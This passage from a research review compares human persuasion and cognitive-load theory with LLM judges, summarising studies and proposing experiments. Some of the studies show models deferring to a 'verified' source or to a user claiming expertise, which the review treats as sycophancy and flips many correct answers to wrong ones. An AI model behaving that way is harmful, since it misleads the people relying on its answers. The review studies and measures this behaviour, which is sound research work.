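| Unimodel, endorsement as long and demanding as the argument | Rises | Rises |
| Reasoning only steadies the judge | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Reasoning justifies the answer the cue suggests | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same or falls |

On the steadiness account, reasoning would make repeated ratings more alike but leave the judge just as responsive to the expert. Neither average should change, because random variation cancels out over many answers. The added consistency could easily look like resistance to the cue in a study that measures only how often verdicts change.

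A brief endorsement cannot distinguish the dual-process theories from Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel, so the researcher should also include a longer one, such as a detailed account of the expert's experience. She should include ambiguous arguments as well. If the judge works like Chaiken and Maheswaran's readers, more reasoning should reduce C when the arguments are clear, but C should remain when they are ambiguous.

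The pattern in the first row could also come from the judge imitating human writing. The researcher could check for this by telling the judge that the decision is important but allowing it no reasoning. If C still fell and Q still rose, the judge would be responding to the description of a situation in which people read carefully, without having reasoned in a trace.

The number of topics matters more than the number of answers per topic, since Kraishan used only five vignettes per bias, which left several consistent results short of statistical significance. The basic test would take 10,800 calls for one judge, with 60 topics, two versions of each argument, three cue conditions, three reasoning budgets and ten answers for each combination.

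## Whether cognitive load has a counterpart in language models

Cognitive load is demand on limited mental resources. In dual-process theories, it reduces people's ability to weigh arguments, so Q should fall and C should rise. Psychologists have often imposed load by making thinking harder, as Petty, Wells and Brock did when they had students track flashing Xs during a message. A reasoning budget does the opposite by giving a model more room to think. Before asking whether load has the predicted effect on a machine judge, we need to know which of the judge's resources could run short.

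### What people and transformers can run out of

The psychologist John Sweller set out cognitive load theory in 1988. It is about working memory, where people hold information while they use it. A classic estimate put its capacity at about seven items. Intrinsic load comes from the task and depends largely on how many elements a person must consider together. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, as when a pupil must look back and forth between a diagram and a separate explanation. If the two together exceed working memory capacity, performance suffers. Sweller's theory deals with learning and problem solving, so it doesn't cover the effect of expert endorsements.

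People can also attend to only a few things at a time, and they don't always use the capacity they have. Thinking takes effort, and a student who has no stake in an exam may not make that effort, even in a quiet room.

A transformer has different limits. Every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so a judge can work longer on a subtle argument only by writing out its reasoning. The attention weights that each token gives to itself and earlier tokens add up to 1, so the relevant tokens may get a smaller share in a long prompt. But a transformer can still draw on every earlier token that remains in the context, whereas a distracted listener may lose a sentence for good. The transformer therefore has more trouble finding and combining information than keeping it.

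Motivation has no obvious counterpart in language models. A model runs the same layers whether the prompt describes a murder trial or a trivial choice. A reasoning model may produce a longer trace when the prompt calls a decision important, and training that penalises long traces could teach it to keep its reasoning short, but it would be responding to wording as it had learned to, not avoiding unpleasant effort. Researchers can still leave motivation out and test ability alone, because dual-process theories predict that low ability and low motivation have the same effect on persuasion.

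Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, equate working memory with a model's "attention budget". As evidence, they measured attention entropy, or how widely a model spreads its attention, on arithmetic problems of similar length. It rose from 4.44 to 4.80 to 5.04 over three levels of difficulty. This fits the analogy, but harder problems may simply require information from more of the prompt, in which case wider attention wouldn't show that the model is nearing a limit. Shang and colleagues describe the similarity to human memory as functional, not mechanistic.

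### Load as a number of tokens

A simpler approach is to count. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, defined intrinsic load as the number of relevant tokens in a prompt and extraneous load as the number of irrelevant ones. A model is overloaded when

relevant tokens + irrelevant tokens > W

where W is its working-memory capacity. The definition is clear, but it leaves out much of what makes a task demanding. A four-line proof can require a reader to relate more elements at once than a long shopping list does, yet the list has the higher count.

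Adapala's results fit the definition poorly. Five models answered questions that required combining several facts, with irrelevant passages mixed in with the relevant ones. Three scored 0% even without the irrelevant passages, and GPT-4o often left out its final answer, so only Gemini 2.0 Flash gave results that are easy to interpret. Its accuracy was 85% with clean prompts and fell to 82%, 78% and 72% as the irrelevant share rose to 20%, 50% and 80%. When Adapala padded the prompts to a matching length with neutral literary text, accuracy was 82%, which was not reliably different from its accuracy with clean prompts. But the padding was irrelevant too, so by token count it was also extraneous load.

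*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on logic puzzles that separated difficulty from length. In each puzzle, a series of statements changes people's attributes, such as the colour of their socks, and the question at the end is about one person. Intrinsic load was the number of interacting people, attributes and conditions. Extraneous load was the share of statements about people other than the one in the question.

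With the number of statements held constant, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of irrelevant statements changed. Accuracy would have stayed flat if it depended only on the total number of tokens, and would have fallen steadily if it depended only on the number of irrelevant ones. One likely reason for the U shape is that replacing relevant statements with irrelevant ones adds distraction but also leaves fewer changes to follow. Length had the largest effect overall, but the effect differed between models. Going from 20 statements to 50 lowered accuracy from 89% to 66% for a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, and from 100% to 98% for GPT-5.

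### CogLoadBench

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied how they presented a problem while keeping the problem itself fixed. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has three families of problem: mathematical word problems, chains of statements in which one substance turns into another and the model must trace the last back to the first, and analogies in which the model infers a rule for altering letter codes. A prompt usually contains several problems and ends with a question about one of them.

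The researchers varied five factors:

- Distractor quantity: how many other problems the prompt contains.
- Distractor similarity: how closely those problems resemble the target.
- Task interference: a second task, such as remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears, or multiplying 34 by 26 without showing the working.
- Discontinuity: whether the statements are in order, shuffled within each problem, or interleaved across problems.
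- Underspecification: whether the model must infer something that the original stated, such as whom or what "the latter" refers to.

The experiment ran five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems per condition in each family. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after each change.

| Change in presentation | Mathematics | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
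| From 1 problem to 50 (20 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| From dissimilar to similar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Remembering three words | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |
| Counting "the" | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Multiplying 34 by 26 | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Interleaving the statements | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
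| Leaving something to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Interleaving the statements cut accuracy in mathematics from 89.5% to 55.1%. Remembering three words, which is close to a standard load task for people, left average accuracy in mathematics unchanged and lowered it by 6.5 points in analogies. The mathematics average was unchanged because a rise from 58.5% to 73.0% by Llama 3.1 (8B) offset losses of between 1 and 6 points by four other models. Llama also gained 11.5 points when the second task was multiplication, and load theory gives no reason to expect a second task to improve accuracy.

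Even so, the small effect of the memory task makes sense, because the same task may make quite different demands on people and models. A person has to hold the three words in working memory, but a model only has to copy them from the prompt at the end. Multiplication is a better counterpart because the prompt doesn't contain the product, though a model may be able to put off the calculation until it has answered the main question.

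Interleaving may hurt performance because the causal mask makes the model process each statement without access to later ones. When a statement comes before the one it depends on, the model has to combine the two later, whereas a person could go back and reread the page. The effect of similar distractors also varied too much to suggest one shared limit. In the analogies, these distractors showed a rival rule, which is misleading as well as distracting. In the chains, where the names in the question identified the right statements, accuracy rose by 4 points with similar distractors.

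Gupta and colleagues took the five factors from experiments on people, but they didn't test people on the CogLoadBench problems and leave a matched human study to later work. So it isn't yet clear whether people and models would find the same versions hard.

The effects extend to larger models and ordinary documents. When GPT-5 had to find a clause among 50 passages from legal contracts instead of in a single passage, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 68.5 to 40.8 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 78.0 to 53.6.

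### The Extraneous Load Score

Gupta and colleagues also looked for load in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as a model reads a prompt. They computed 30 features from the activations, including how large and how concentrated they were, how much they changed between layers, and how closely the question's activations matched those of the rest of the prompt. For each model, they then trained a small neural network on these features to tell low-load from high-load versions of the same problems. The network's output, the Extraneous Load Score, ranges from 0 to 1 and is available before the language model starts writing its answer.

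On new problems, high-load prompts scored above low-load ones at least 99.8% of the time for distractor quantity, interference and discontinuity, 92.4% for similarity and 70.5% for underspecification. Guessing would give 50%. The score changed little with difficulty. Harder problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points in mathematics and 56.6 in analogies, but they raised the score in mathematics and lowered it in analogies by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load.

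These results establish that presentation has an effect on the activations distinct from that of difficulty, but not that the model is overloaded. The prompts differ in wording, and a request to multiply 34 by 26 will change the activations whether or not it overloads the model. If the score measured a general state, a network trained on four of the factors should recognise the fifth. Gupta and colleagues tested this and found success rates of 98.9% for distractor quantity, 75.4% for discontinuity, 57.9% for similarity, 47.0% for underspecification and 45.8% for interference. They conclude that no single direction in the activations covers every kind of load. Four pairs of examples of the missing factor raised the average from 65.0% to 85.0%, so the features are useful, but the network needed examples of most kinds of load to recognise them.

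An intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation. Gupta and colleagues estimated a direction in the activations that predicted a loss of accuracy. They then weakened it, a technique called steering, while two Qwen3 models read contracts and scientific papers. Across 12 settings, this raised the overlap score by 0.42 points on average, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. The score rose in nine settings, but only one of those gains was more than twice its standard error. For Qwen3-14B, going from one contract passage to 50 had lowered the score by 29.1 points, and steering at 50 passages recovered about 0.4. The direction may contribute slightly to the loss, but most of the loss must have other causes.

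### Why lower accuracy isn't enough

If these findings carry over to judging, a judge under load will make more mistakes. Persuasion theory makes a more specific prediction, which is that the mistakes will increasingly follow the cue. A measure from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, helps to separate the two:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

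The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Judge | Accuracy, longer answer right | Accuracy, shorter answer right | Average | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without load | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10 |
| Guesses half the time under load | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 5 |
| Relies more on length under load | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 35 |

The two judges under load are equally inaccurate, but only the one in the last row behaves as the dual-process theories predict. The guessing judge has become less sensitive to everything, including the cue. CogLoadBench reports accuracy on problems with no persuasive cue, so its results can't show which kind of judge a loaded model would be.

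Researchers sometimes assume that cognitive load has a counterpart in language models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cites cognitive load theory for the claim that complex overall judgements make evaluators more prone to shortcuts, and uses this claim to justify splitting a judgement into separate criteria. Splitting may well reduce the bias, but that wouldn't show that load had caused it, because a list of criteria also specifies what the judge should look for.

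### Judges with rubrics and reference answers

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to testing for a counterpart to cognitive load in model judges. Judges often receive a rubric or a reference answer along with the response, and the study examined whether this extra material also misleads them. Its basic dataset has 1,056 pairs of responses across 12 kinds of task. Another model rewrote the weaker response in each pair to exaggerate features of the reference or rubric, within limits meant to preserve the response's meaning.

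A reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0% on the original responses but lowered it from 59.7% to 58.1% on the rewritten ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the original responses and lowered it by 4.5 points on the rewritten ones.

The judge had more to read and relied more on a superficial resemblance, roughly as persuasion theory predicts. But besides adding load, the reference supplied what the weaker response had come to resemble, so a judge without it had much less of a cue to follow. An irrelevant document of the same length would have added load without supplying the cue.

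Accuracy also fluctuated more on complex tasks such as coding and translation than on classification or summarisation. Greater intrinsic load could explain this. Another possible explanation is that mistakes in code and translations are harder to verify, which would make the evidence more ambiguous. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that a cue can influence even careful readers when the evidence is ambiguous.

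Long rubrics tended to make judges give similar scores on every criterion, even when a response was clearly weaker on some of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It was strong in creative writing, where the rubric asked for broad impressions, and weaker in role-play, where judges deducted points for particular faults.

In role-play dialogues with up to 20 faults, judges found no more than about 15 when they considered all the criteria together. This ceiling disappeared when they considered one criterion at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues call this an attention limit, and it is the study's most direct sign that a judge's capacity is limited. However, judges working on one criterion at a time still reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. An attention limit doesn't explain these invented faults, so the judges may partly have been producing a typical number of criticisms.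 Even a true limit would show only that a judge under heavy load examines the text less thoroughly, not whether it relies on cues instead.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that position bias varied substantially between judges and datasets, and suggests that some judges rely on position instead of quality, especially when the outputs are long. To attribute this to cognitive load, researchers would need to compare the same judge's verdicts on the same pair of texts with and without an added burden.

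### Varying load, argument quality and cue together

A decisive experiment would vary all three independently in one judge. The researcher could reuse the pretested arguments from the proposed test of reasoning and have the judge choose between a strong and a weak argument for the same claim, one under an expert's name and the other under a layperson's. She would then swap the names. Q is how far the judge's choices favour the strong argument, and C is how far they shift when the names are swapped. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used similar label swaps. On one dataset, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16% towards whichever text had the more recent date, and Gemini's by 4%. Swapping names is better than comparing long and short answers because the texts stay the same.

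To increase load, she could put a long transcript before the arguments and have the judge answer questions about it too, or add many criteria to the rubric. Each version needs a control of equal length that makes no extra demand on the judge. Interleaving sentences had the largest effect on mathematics in CogLoadBench, but it would be a poor choice here because it would also make the arguments worse.

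The names must also be equally easy to find in every condition. If the extra material separated them from the arguments, C could fall just because the judge could no longer match names to arguments. She should cap the length of the judge's reasoning, or at least record it, because longer reasoning might compensate for the load.

Questions about which premise supports the conclusion would show whether the load had worked, independently of any fall in Q.

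If Q fell and C rose, the judge would show the pattern that dual-process theories predict. If both fell, load would only have made the judge less discriminating. A fall in Q with no change in C would be harder to interpret, because the name would account for more of the judge's remaining consistency without gaining influence. As in the test of reasoning, she could add a longer endorsement to check the unimodel. The unimodel predicts that load would weaken the effect of this endorsement along with that of the arguments.

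Establishing a condition match would require people to judge the same arguments under load as well. Their second task can differ from the model's, since remembering a few words burdens a person but hardly affects a model. The researcher could choose a task for each that lowers comprehension of the arguments by about the same amount, and then compare how C changes.

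## How language models weigh the credibility of a source

A judge that gives an answer more credit because an expert endorsed it may be using good evidence, since experts are right about their subject more often than other people. C, the difference that a cue makes, can therefore be above zero whether the judge took a shortcut or reasoned sensibly. Telling these apart requires some idea of how much a source should count.

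### How far a reliable source should move a judge

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A judge leans towards A, and a source that is right 80% of the time says B. If B is correct, there is an 80% chance that the source says B. If A is correct, there is only a 20% chance. The source's answer is four times as likely when B is correct, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on B by four:

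odds on B afterwards = odds on B beforehand × (0.8 / 0.2)

| Confidence in A beforehand | Confidence in A afterwards | Answer to give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | B |
| 60% | 27% | B |
| 80% | 50% | Either |
| 90% | 69% | A |
| 99% | 96% | A |

The judge should switch to the source's answer only if the source's reliability exceeds the judge's confidence in its own answer. The calculation assumes that the source reached its answer independently. If the source and the judge both relied on the same web page, the source's agreement would add little. The calculation also assumes that the judge knows the source is 80% reliable. If a note only calls the source an expert, the judge has to guess that figure.

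This makes tests of persuasion theory harder to interpret. The source's disagreement lowers confidence by 33 points in someone who starts at 60%, but by only 12 points in someone who starts at 95%. People who have worked through the arguments are usually more confident, so a source should move them less, even if they give it the same weight as careless readers do. A single process can therefore produce C(low) > C(high), the pattern that dual-process theories predict. Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel is close to this account, since it treats an expert's recommendation as one more piece of evidence.

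However, if a judge uses a source sensibly, the source should have more influence when it has been right more often and less when the judge's own confidence is higher. The source should not gain influence by merely repeating itself.

Whether a source's credibility is relevant also depends on the task. Knowing who supports an answer is useful when a model has to decide whether it is true, but not when a model has to grade how well an essay argues, because the same words deserve the same mark whoever wrote them. Most research on source credibility in language models has tested question-answering, so we should be careful about applying its results to models used as judges.

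### Track records that models recognise but don't use

The most direct evidence of a source's reliability is how often it has been right before. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios to see whether they use this evidence. In one scenario, the model must decide whether a binder was in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record shows where the binder was at 10:00, and two observers then make conflicting reports. The model also sees how each observer did on eight earlier reports. One was right seven times and the other four.

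In separate requests, the model had to identify the observer with the better record and choose the location that the evidence supported better. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured

swap effect = share choosing B when B's observer has the better record − share choosing B when A's observer has it

A common way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one success and one failure to the record. This makes the better observer (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 80% reliable and the other 50% reliable, the same as chance. If nothing else favours either location, the better observer's answer has an 80% chance of being right. A model that always chose the more likely answer would have a swap effect of 100 points, while one that chose each answer as often as it was likely to be right would have an effect of 60.

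The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. In the last column, a negative number means the model favoured whichever report came later in the text.

| Model | Identified the better source | Swap effect (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
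| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 |

All seven models could almost always say which observer had the better record, but the records had no effect on Qwen3.8's choices and completely determined GPT-6 Sol's. Restricting the analysis to scenarios where Qwen3.5 (27B) had correctly identified the better source did not change its swap effect. However, when both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5 (27B) never recognised that they were equal.

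A small swap effect isn't always a mistake, because Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, and a model could reasonably trust the 10:00 record more than either observer. A shift of 43.7 points towards the later paragraph is harder to defend. Some of the differences between models may also come from their settings, because the Qwen models answered without a reasoning mode and the commercial models used their providers' settings.

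Some models that ignored track records did respond to whether a second speaker added a separate observation. Repeating one report shifted Qwen3.5 (27B)'s choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation shifted them by 5.7. When the second speaker passed on a separate observation instead, the shift was 58.7 points. In GPT-5.4, that last change made a difference of 75.0 points. This pattern fits Bayes' rule, since only a separate observation adds evidence. Other models responded to mere repetition, which shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17.3 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23.0 points in the opposite direction.

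Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger showed in 2000 that people, too, rely more on advisers who have been more accurate in the past. The four models at the bottom of the table therefore show the same effect as people, while the Qwen models show little sign of it. All of these models were answering questions rather than judging texts.

### Making a track record count

Zhang and colleagues also added text just before the final question to try to change how three Qwen models used the records. The table gives the swap effect, in points, over all 500 scenarios.

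| Added text | Qwen3.5 (9B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened. It had the largest effect on the 27-billion-parameter models, which may simply have been following an instruction. The 9-billion-parameter model followed only part of the rule. The observers' records still did not affect its choices, but the effect of a separate observation rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

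Restating the records is more informative because it added no evidence or advice, yet the records began to affect the output of models that had previously ignored them. The restatement could have prompted the larger models to apply a rule such as "reliable sources are right", as in Chaiken's heuristic processing. But it also put the records closer to the question, and one of these models already tended strongly to favour later text. The irrelevant text controls for the added length but not for the position of the records. Repeating the records at the start of the prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

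When another trusted record stated where the binder was at 14:00, all three models answered correctly under every condition. The added text changed how they weighed uncertain evidence but did not make them overlook conclusive evidence.

### Answers that change for a "verified" source

A reader can take in a source's label more quickly than it can compare track records. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested the effect of a label on eight models, using trivia questions with two possible answers. When asked which planet has a moon called Ophelia, Qwen3.5 (27B) correctly answered Uranus, but it answered Saturn when a note added that this was the answer according to "the verified source".

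The main measure was how many correct answers changed to the wrong answer in the note.

| Model | Wrong without a note | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2 (32B) | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 (32B) | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

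The error rates in the middle column make these figures less alarming. OLMo-3.1 answered more than half of the questions incorrectly without a note, so following a source that was better than chance was reasonable. It also could not detect that the source was unreliable, because each note came in a separate request.

The same defence is weaker for Grok. Suppose for simplicity that each of its answers was either certain or a random guess. An error rate of 9.4% on two-option questions would then mean that it guessed about 19% of the time and was right on half of those guesses. Only these lucky guesses, about a tenth of its correct answers, should flip when a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees. Grok flipped 87.5% of its correct answers. The word "verified" may suggest a far more reliable source, and real models are seldom certain of anything. Even so, Grok would have had to give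 the note more weight than its own knowledge on nearly every question.

Models that knew more did not reliably flip less often. GPT-5.4 made about a third as many errors as Qwen3.5 but flipped almost exactly as often. A better test of the Bayesian account would compare questions on which the same model was more and less confident, but the figures above don't include that comparison.

Stronger wording had more effect. In all five models with publicly available weights, a hedged note ("One source suggests…") changed the fewest answers and a note mentioning a verified source changed the most, although the wordings in between did not always fall in order. Gemma 4 gave wrong answers about 13% of the time after hedged wording, 21% after an assertive claim with no verified source, and 66% or 67% after notes that mentioned a verified source. The models may have been updating sensibly, since a verified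 claim should count for more than a suggestion, or they may have been following a rule of thumb triggered by the word "verified".

Both studies tested Qwen3.5 (27B) and GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5 hardly responded to observers' track records but changed 44.9% of its correct answers in response to a verified source. GPT-5.4 showed a similar contrast, with a swap effect of 6.3 points and a flip rate of 44.7%. The test designs could explain some of this contrast, because the observers contradicted each other, while no other source contradicted the verified one. Still, a model that used credibility mainly as evidence of reliability should respond to a record of being right, and these two responded much more to being told that a source was trustworthy.

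Kumar and Chopra's models, like Hovland and Weiss's students, gave more weight to claims from more credible sources. This is an effect match, again in models answering questions, but not a condition match, because the experiment did not vary how much the models thought or how strong the case for each answer was.

### Deference to sources and deference to users

Deference to sources seems to be partly distinct from sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who says "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the same wrong answer. The source raised GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers by 79.3 points, while the user raised it by 20.8. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 79.6 and 0.8. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and the OLMo models. The wording is not quite matched, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified".

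To find out whether the two kinds of deference work differently inside the models, Kumar and Chopra intervened on their activations. They took the average activations for prompts in which a verified source gave the wrong answer, and subtracted the average for the same questions without a note. The difference is a source direction. Prompts with the self-described expert gave a user direction in the same way. Removing a direction v from activations h leaves

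h′ = h − (h · v) v

where v has length 1 and h · v measures how far h extends along v. With only two numbers, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

The table shows how removing each direction changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source gave the wrong answer | When a user gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
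| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction mostly affected deference to users, and removing the source direction mostly affected deference to sources. The separation was one-sided in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users at least as much as removing the user direction did. Removing a third direction, for the model's general manner as an assistant, changed little in these three models. In OLMo-2, removing this third direction reduced deference to sources by 70.1 points, so Kumar and Chopra draw no conclusion about that model.

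The source and user directions were nevertheless almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.995, where 1 would mean the same direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small part represents who did. They did not isolate the shared part, but they built a separate intervention from the difference between source and user prompts. Shifting the activations from "source" towards "user" closed 55% to 61% of the gap in deference without changing the text, and shifting them the other way made the models defer more to users.

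They also fitted an authority direction, using notes that endorsed both correct and wrong answers. Adding it to prompts with no note made OLMo-3.1 switch to the wrong answer on 58.8% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Qwen3.5 on 16.1%. Removing it cut Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers after a misleading note from 42.7% to 5.2%. The reductions in GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 were smaller, at 15.9 and 19.4 points, and may be overstated because in some responses counted as recoveries, the model still stated the wrong answer in its sentence and then added the correct one after an answer marker.

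Directions fitted on trivia also worked in other formats. Removing the source direction reduced wrong answers by 22 to 31 points when the endorsement appeared in a retrieved document. Removing directions for pleasant or exciting language had almost no effect, so the models were not just responding to a confident tone.

Gemma 4 was an exception. Stronger wording in the note moved its activations further along the authority direction, but removing that direction barely changed its answers. A model's activations can therefore encode an endorsement along a direction that doesn't control its answer, just as a model can identify the better source without acting on it.

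These are the section's best data on process, because they come from changing the models' internals and observing the result. Whether they show that models and people use the same process depends on the human theory. Psychologists distinguish accepting a claim because its source probably knows from going along with someone to be agreeable, and a partial separation between sources and users fits that distinction. Chaiken's heuristic processing requires that the models represent credibility and apply a rule to it. To show this, Kumar and Chopra would need to compare good sources with poor ones, but they fitted the directions by comparing prompts with and without an endorsement.

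### Institutions, individuals and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked which kinds of sources language models trust when the sources have no stated record or flattering label. They tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values.

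Each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Because both the facts and the sources were fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned about either. For a given conflict,

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to answer A. If naming a newspaper for A and a social media user for B raises that probability from 50% to 62%, the model prefers the newspaper by 12 points. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

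Governments ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The ranking hardly changed when the models were also allowed to say that the question had no answer, which most of them rarely did.

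Personal characteristics had weak effects that matched human results less closely. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, as humans do. But most also slightly favoured women, whereas Schuster and colleagues cite studies in which people found men more credible. People tend to trust usernames based on real names, while the models had no consistent preference. The models matched people on some features of a source but not others, which weakens any claim that they have simply acquired a human sense of credibility.

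The sources that models said they trusted were not always the ones they favoured in practice. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models to name the more credible source in each of 15 contrasts. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger. In 38 cases, the two differed significantly in direction. For example, Gemma 3 (27B) and Llama 3.1 (70B) named older people as more credible but had favoured younger people's information when resolving conflicts.

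Repetition reversed the ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against the same social media claim presented in three ways, and measured how far source preferences shifted from the original comparison.

| Social media evidence | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |
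| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

Every model came to prefer the social media claim when shown two copies of the table, but the models kept their preference for the government when two users were named above a single table.

Believing two social media users over a government agency could be reasonable. If the agency is right 80% of the time and each user is independently right 70% of the time, the users' agreement multiplies the odds in favour of their claim by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, compared with 4 for the agency. If each user is right only 60% of the time, the factor falls to 2.25 and the agency is more credible. At any accuracy rate, one table attributed to two users is as much evidence as two tables attributed to one user each, and repetition by the same user adds no evidence, but the models responded mainly to the number of copies.

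Repetition can override the credibility of a source in people too, according to research that Schuster and colleagues cite. The effect in models closely resembles the one in people, but the causes may differ. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by processing fluency, whereas a model might give a value a higher probability just because its tokens appear more often in the prompt. The models also had to answer with a single token, without any reasoning that might have helped them notice that two tables were the same.

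Telling models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues used conflicts between newspapers and individuals to train Gemma 3 (4B) to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. They then tested it on conflicts involving governments and social media users, with an instruction to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, so the training carried over to kinds of source it had not included.

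### Authority and evidence on health claims

In their Missouri study, Petty and colleagues varied both the source and the quality of the arguments. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) did something similar with four language models and 12 health claims. Four of the claims were clearly false, such as the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. Another four exaggerated a real effect. The remaining four were broadly defensible but stated in absolute terms, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit over 7,500.

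Each model first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and wrote a counterclaim to its own position. It then saw its earlier rating, the counterclaim, a source and a description of evidence, and rated the claim again. The source was an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence ranged from an uncontrolled pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. Qi and Lerman numbered both sets of levels from 1 to 4 and calculated

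trust elasticity = shift towards the counterclaim / (authority level × evidence level)

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune to persuasion on clearly false claims but open to it on the others. However, their score divides each shift by authority and evidence, which makes it hard to interpret. A one-point shift scores 1 after a Reddit user's pilot study but 0.06 after a WHO trial. A model that moved one point in all 16 conditions would average only 0.27, almost exactly Llama's score on the false claims, so a score near zero can reflect a real change of view.

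The unadjusted ratings do suggest such a change. Qi and Lerman report in their appendix that when the source was the WHO, all four models moved one to two points on average towards the false claims. That is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen, since no combination of source and evidence persuaded it on two of the four claims. Some movement could be sensible, because a real WHO statement about a large trial would be strong evidence, but a well-informed model might also conclude that the WHO never made the statement.

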